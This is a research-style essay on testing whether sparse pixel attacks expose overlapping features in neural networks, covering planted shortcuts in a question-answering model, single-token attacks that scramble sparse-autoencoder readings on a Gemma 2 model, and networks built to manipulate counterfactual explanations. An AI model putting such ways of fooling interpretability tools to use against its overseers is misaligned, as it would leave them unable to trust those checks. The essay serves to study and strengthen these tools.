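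They also planted a flaw by training a question-answering model on passages in which "It is interesting to note that" often came just before the correct answer. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of the edits for this model. The model's test accuracy was 84%, the same as the normal model's, so accuracy wouldn't have revealed the flaw. An attribution method would also miss the flaw in a passage without the phrase, because such methods can only score words already in the passage.

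### Can an SAE confirm the explanation?

After an attack, one could use a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active. But Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that changing one token can alter an SAE's readings a lot. They compared the most active SAE features before and after the change:

overlap = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

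On one large Gemma 2 model, a single adversarial token reduced this overlap to roughly 20–30%. Another version of the attack nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. Attacks aimed at switching off individual active features succeeded about 90% of the time.

To check whether the language model itself had changed, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as whether it was a harmful request or a business headline. After the attack, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The researchers also read the model's summaries of the texts, which rarely reflected the new token. They didn't measure how much the model's outputs changed in general.

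This doesn't prove that the SAE misrepresented the model. An SAE receives only the activations, so its output can't change unless they do. One new word can alter much of a 15-word text's meaning and still leave it recognisable as a business headline. Top-k lists can also exaggerate small changes. If the last feature on the list has an activation of 0.51 and the next feature has 0.49, a tiny shift can swap them.

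Still, SAE readings change too easily to confirm an explanation on their own. Even when Li and colleagues replaced a word with a synonym, the overlap fell to 66–73%, although none of the individual features they were tracking switched on or off.

Suppose that altering five pixels changes a network's answer from "dog" to "cat", and that an SAE feature for car wheels becomes active. Interference between wheels and cats could explain the error, but the feature may also have switched on for reasons unrelated to the decision. If only one in 10,000 features does that, an SAE with 131,000 features will have about 13 of them. Li and colleagues aimed most of their attacks at the SAE itself, so an attack on an image network's decision may disturb the SAE's features less. Either way, the wheel feature is only a candidate explanation until someone removes its effect and checks whether the network returns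 to "dog".

### A test for a handful of pixels

These studies suggest a six-step test of whether a pixel-sparse attack has revealed overlapping features. Each step has a result that would support that claim.

| Step | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Try random sets of equally many pixels from the same part of the picture, and search for the best colours | Random sets rarely change the decision |
| Repeat the attack from other starting points, with other attacks and on slightly shifted pictures | The same pixels, or at least the same internal features, keep returning |
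| Attack networks with randomised weights or labels | The chosen pixels change |
| Attack networks with planted overlaps, and matched networks without them | The attack identifies the planted pair much more often when the overlap exists |
| Restore the suspected feature's original activation | The margin recovers, but restoring other features has little effect |
| Predict the effect on unseen pictures | Most predictions succeed, and control changes mostly fail |

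Pruning should first remove unnecessary pixels from the attacked set. If none of 100 random sets of pixels changes the decision, even with the best colours the search can find, the true share of sets that would change it is probably below 3%. If half of them change it, the location of the attacked pixels means little.

Different attacks can change different pixels in the same input, and shifting the input slightly can make the results vary even more. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a table of crime data so that a small shift led the search to a much smaller change that altered the decision. With one search method, the average size of the change fell from 35.31 to 1.76. They designed the networks to do this, but a search can also get stuck at a poor solution in an ordinary network. If ten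 attacks change different pixels but all activate the wheel feature, the claim about wheels is still worth testing, even though the claim about particular pixels fails.

The step of testing on randomised networks comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and checked whether attribution maps changed. They also tested maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same map after the weights were randomised. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map.

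A sparse attack needs a slightly different check, because a random network's decisions are arbitrary and its margins may be tiny. The attack should change the same number of pixels for the trained and random networks, and lower each network's margin as far as it can instead of stopping when the decision changes. If it picks the same high-contrast pixels for both, their location probably depends on the picture or the architecture, and little on what the network learned.

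*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these checks also depend on the data, and that both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass on specially designed tasks. One design puts a digit and a shape in the same picture, and trains one network to name the digit and another the shape. A sparse attack should then change pixels in different places for each network. Passing this check would show only that the attack depends on the task, so the remaining steps would still be necessary.

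To plant an overlap, researchers need to control the geometry of the network's representations, as Stevinson and colleagues did when they forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the others. An ordinary trojan wouldn't work because the network learns the trigger as direct evidence for a class. Researchers could then measure how well the attack detects the planted overlap. Suppose it identifies the planted pair in 60 of 100 networks with the overlap, but also identifies that pair in 50 of 100 networks without it. A positive result would multiply the odds of a real overlap by only 1.2. With five false alarms instead of 50, it would multiply them by 12.

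**Restored activations.** Let m be the margin on the original picture, on the attacked picture, or on the attacked picture after restoring one feature. The share of the damage that the restoration undoes is

R = (m_restored − m_attacked) / (m_original − m_attacked)

If the margin falls from 4 to −1 and restoring the wheel feature brings it back to 3, R is 0.8. Restoring random features by a similar amount should give R values near zero. Adding the wheel activation to the unattacked picture should also lower its margin.

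The overlap between feature directions can distort this measurement. In the five-feature pentagon, suppose an attack raises input 2, which adds real evidence for class 2. If we then undo the resulting change along feature 3's direction in the two-dimensional layer, R is 0.5 even though feature 3 was never active, because this also removes part of the change along feature 2's direction. Restoring input 3 itself gives the correct R, which is 0 when the attack changed only input 2 and 1 when it changed only input 3. In a deep network, the restoration should therefore happen in an earlier layer, before the features overlap, as in the hidden layer that Wilkinson and Anley could read before compression.

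To test a prediction, the researchers should write down the change, the new pictures and the expected class before running the network, then report every result. A rule such as "a bright green pixel beside a dog's ear produces 'frog'" would be convincing if it worked on 30 of 50 new pictures while other colours and positions worked on three. For the result to support interference specifically, the same rule should fail in a matched network without the overlap. If the pixels work only on the original picture, the attack may still have exploited interference, but the researchers have not found a rule that applies to other pictures.

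None of the sparse-attack studies discussed so far carried out this full sequence, though some compared an attack with random pixels or repeated it with different seeds. Planting overlaps in small networks would be a sensible place to start, because researchers would know the right answer and small networks take little compute to train. If a sparse attack can't reveal planted overlaps, there's little reason to trust it to reveal unknown ones in an ImageNet network.
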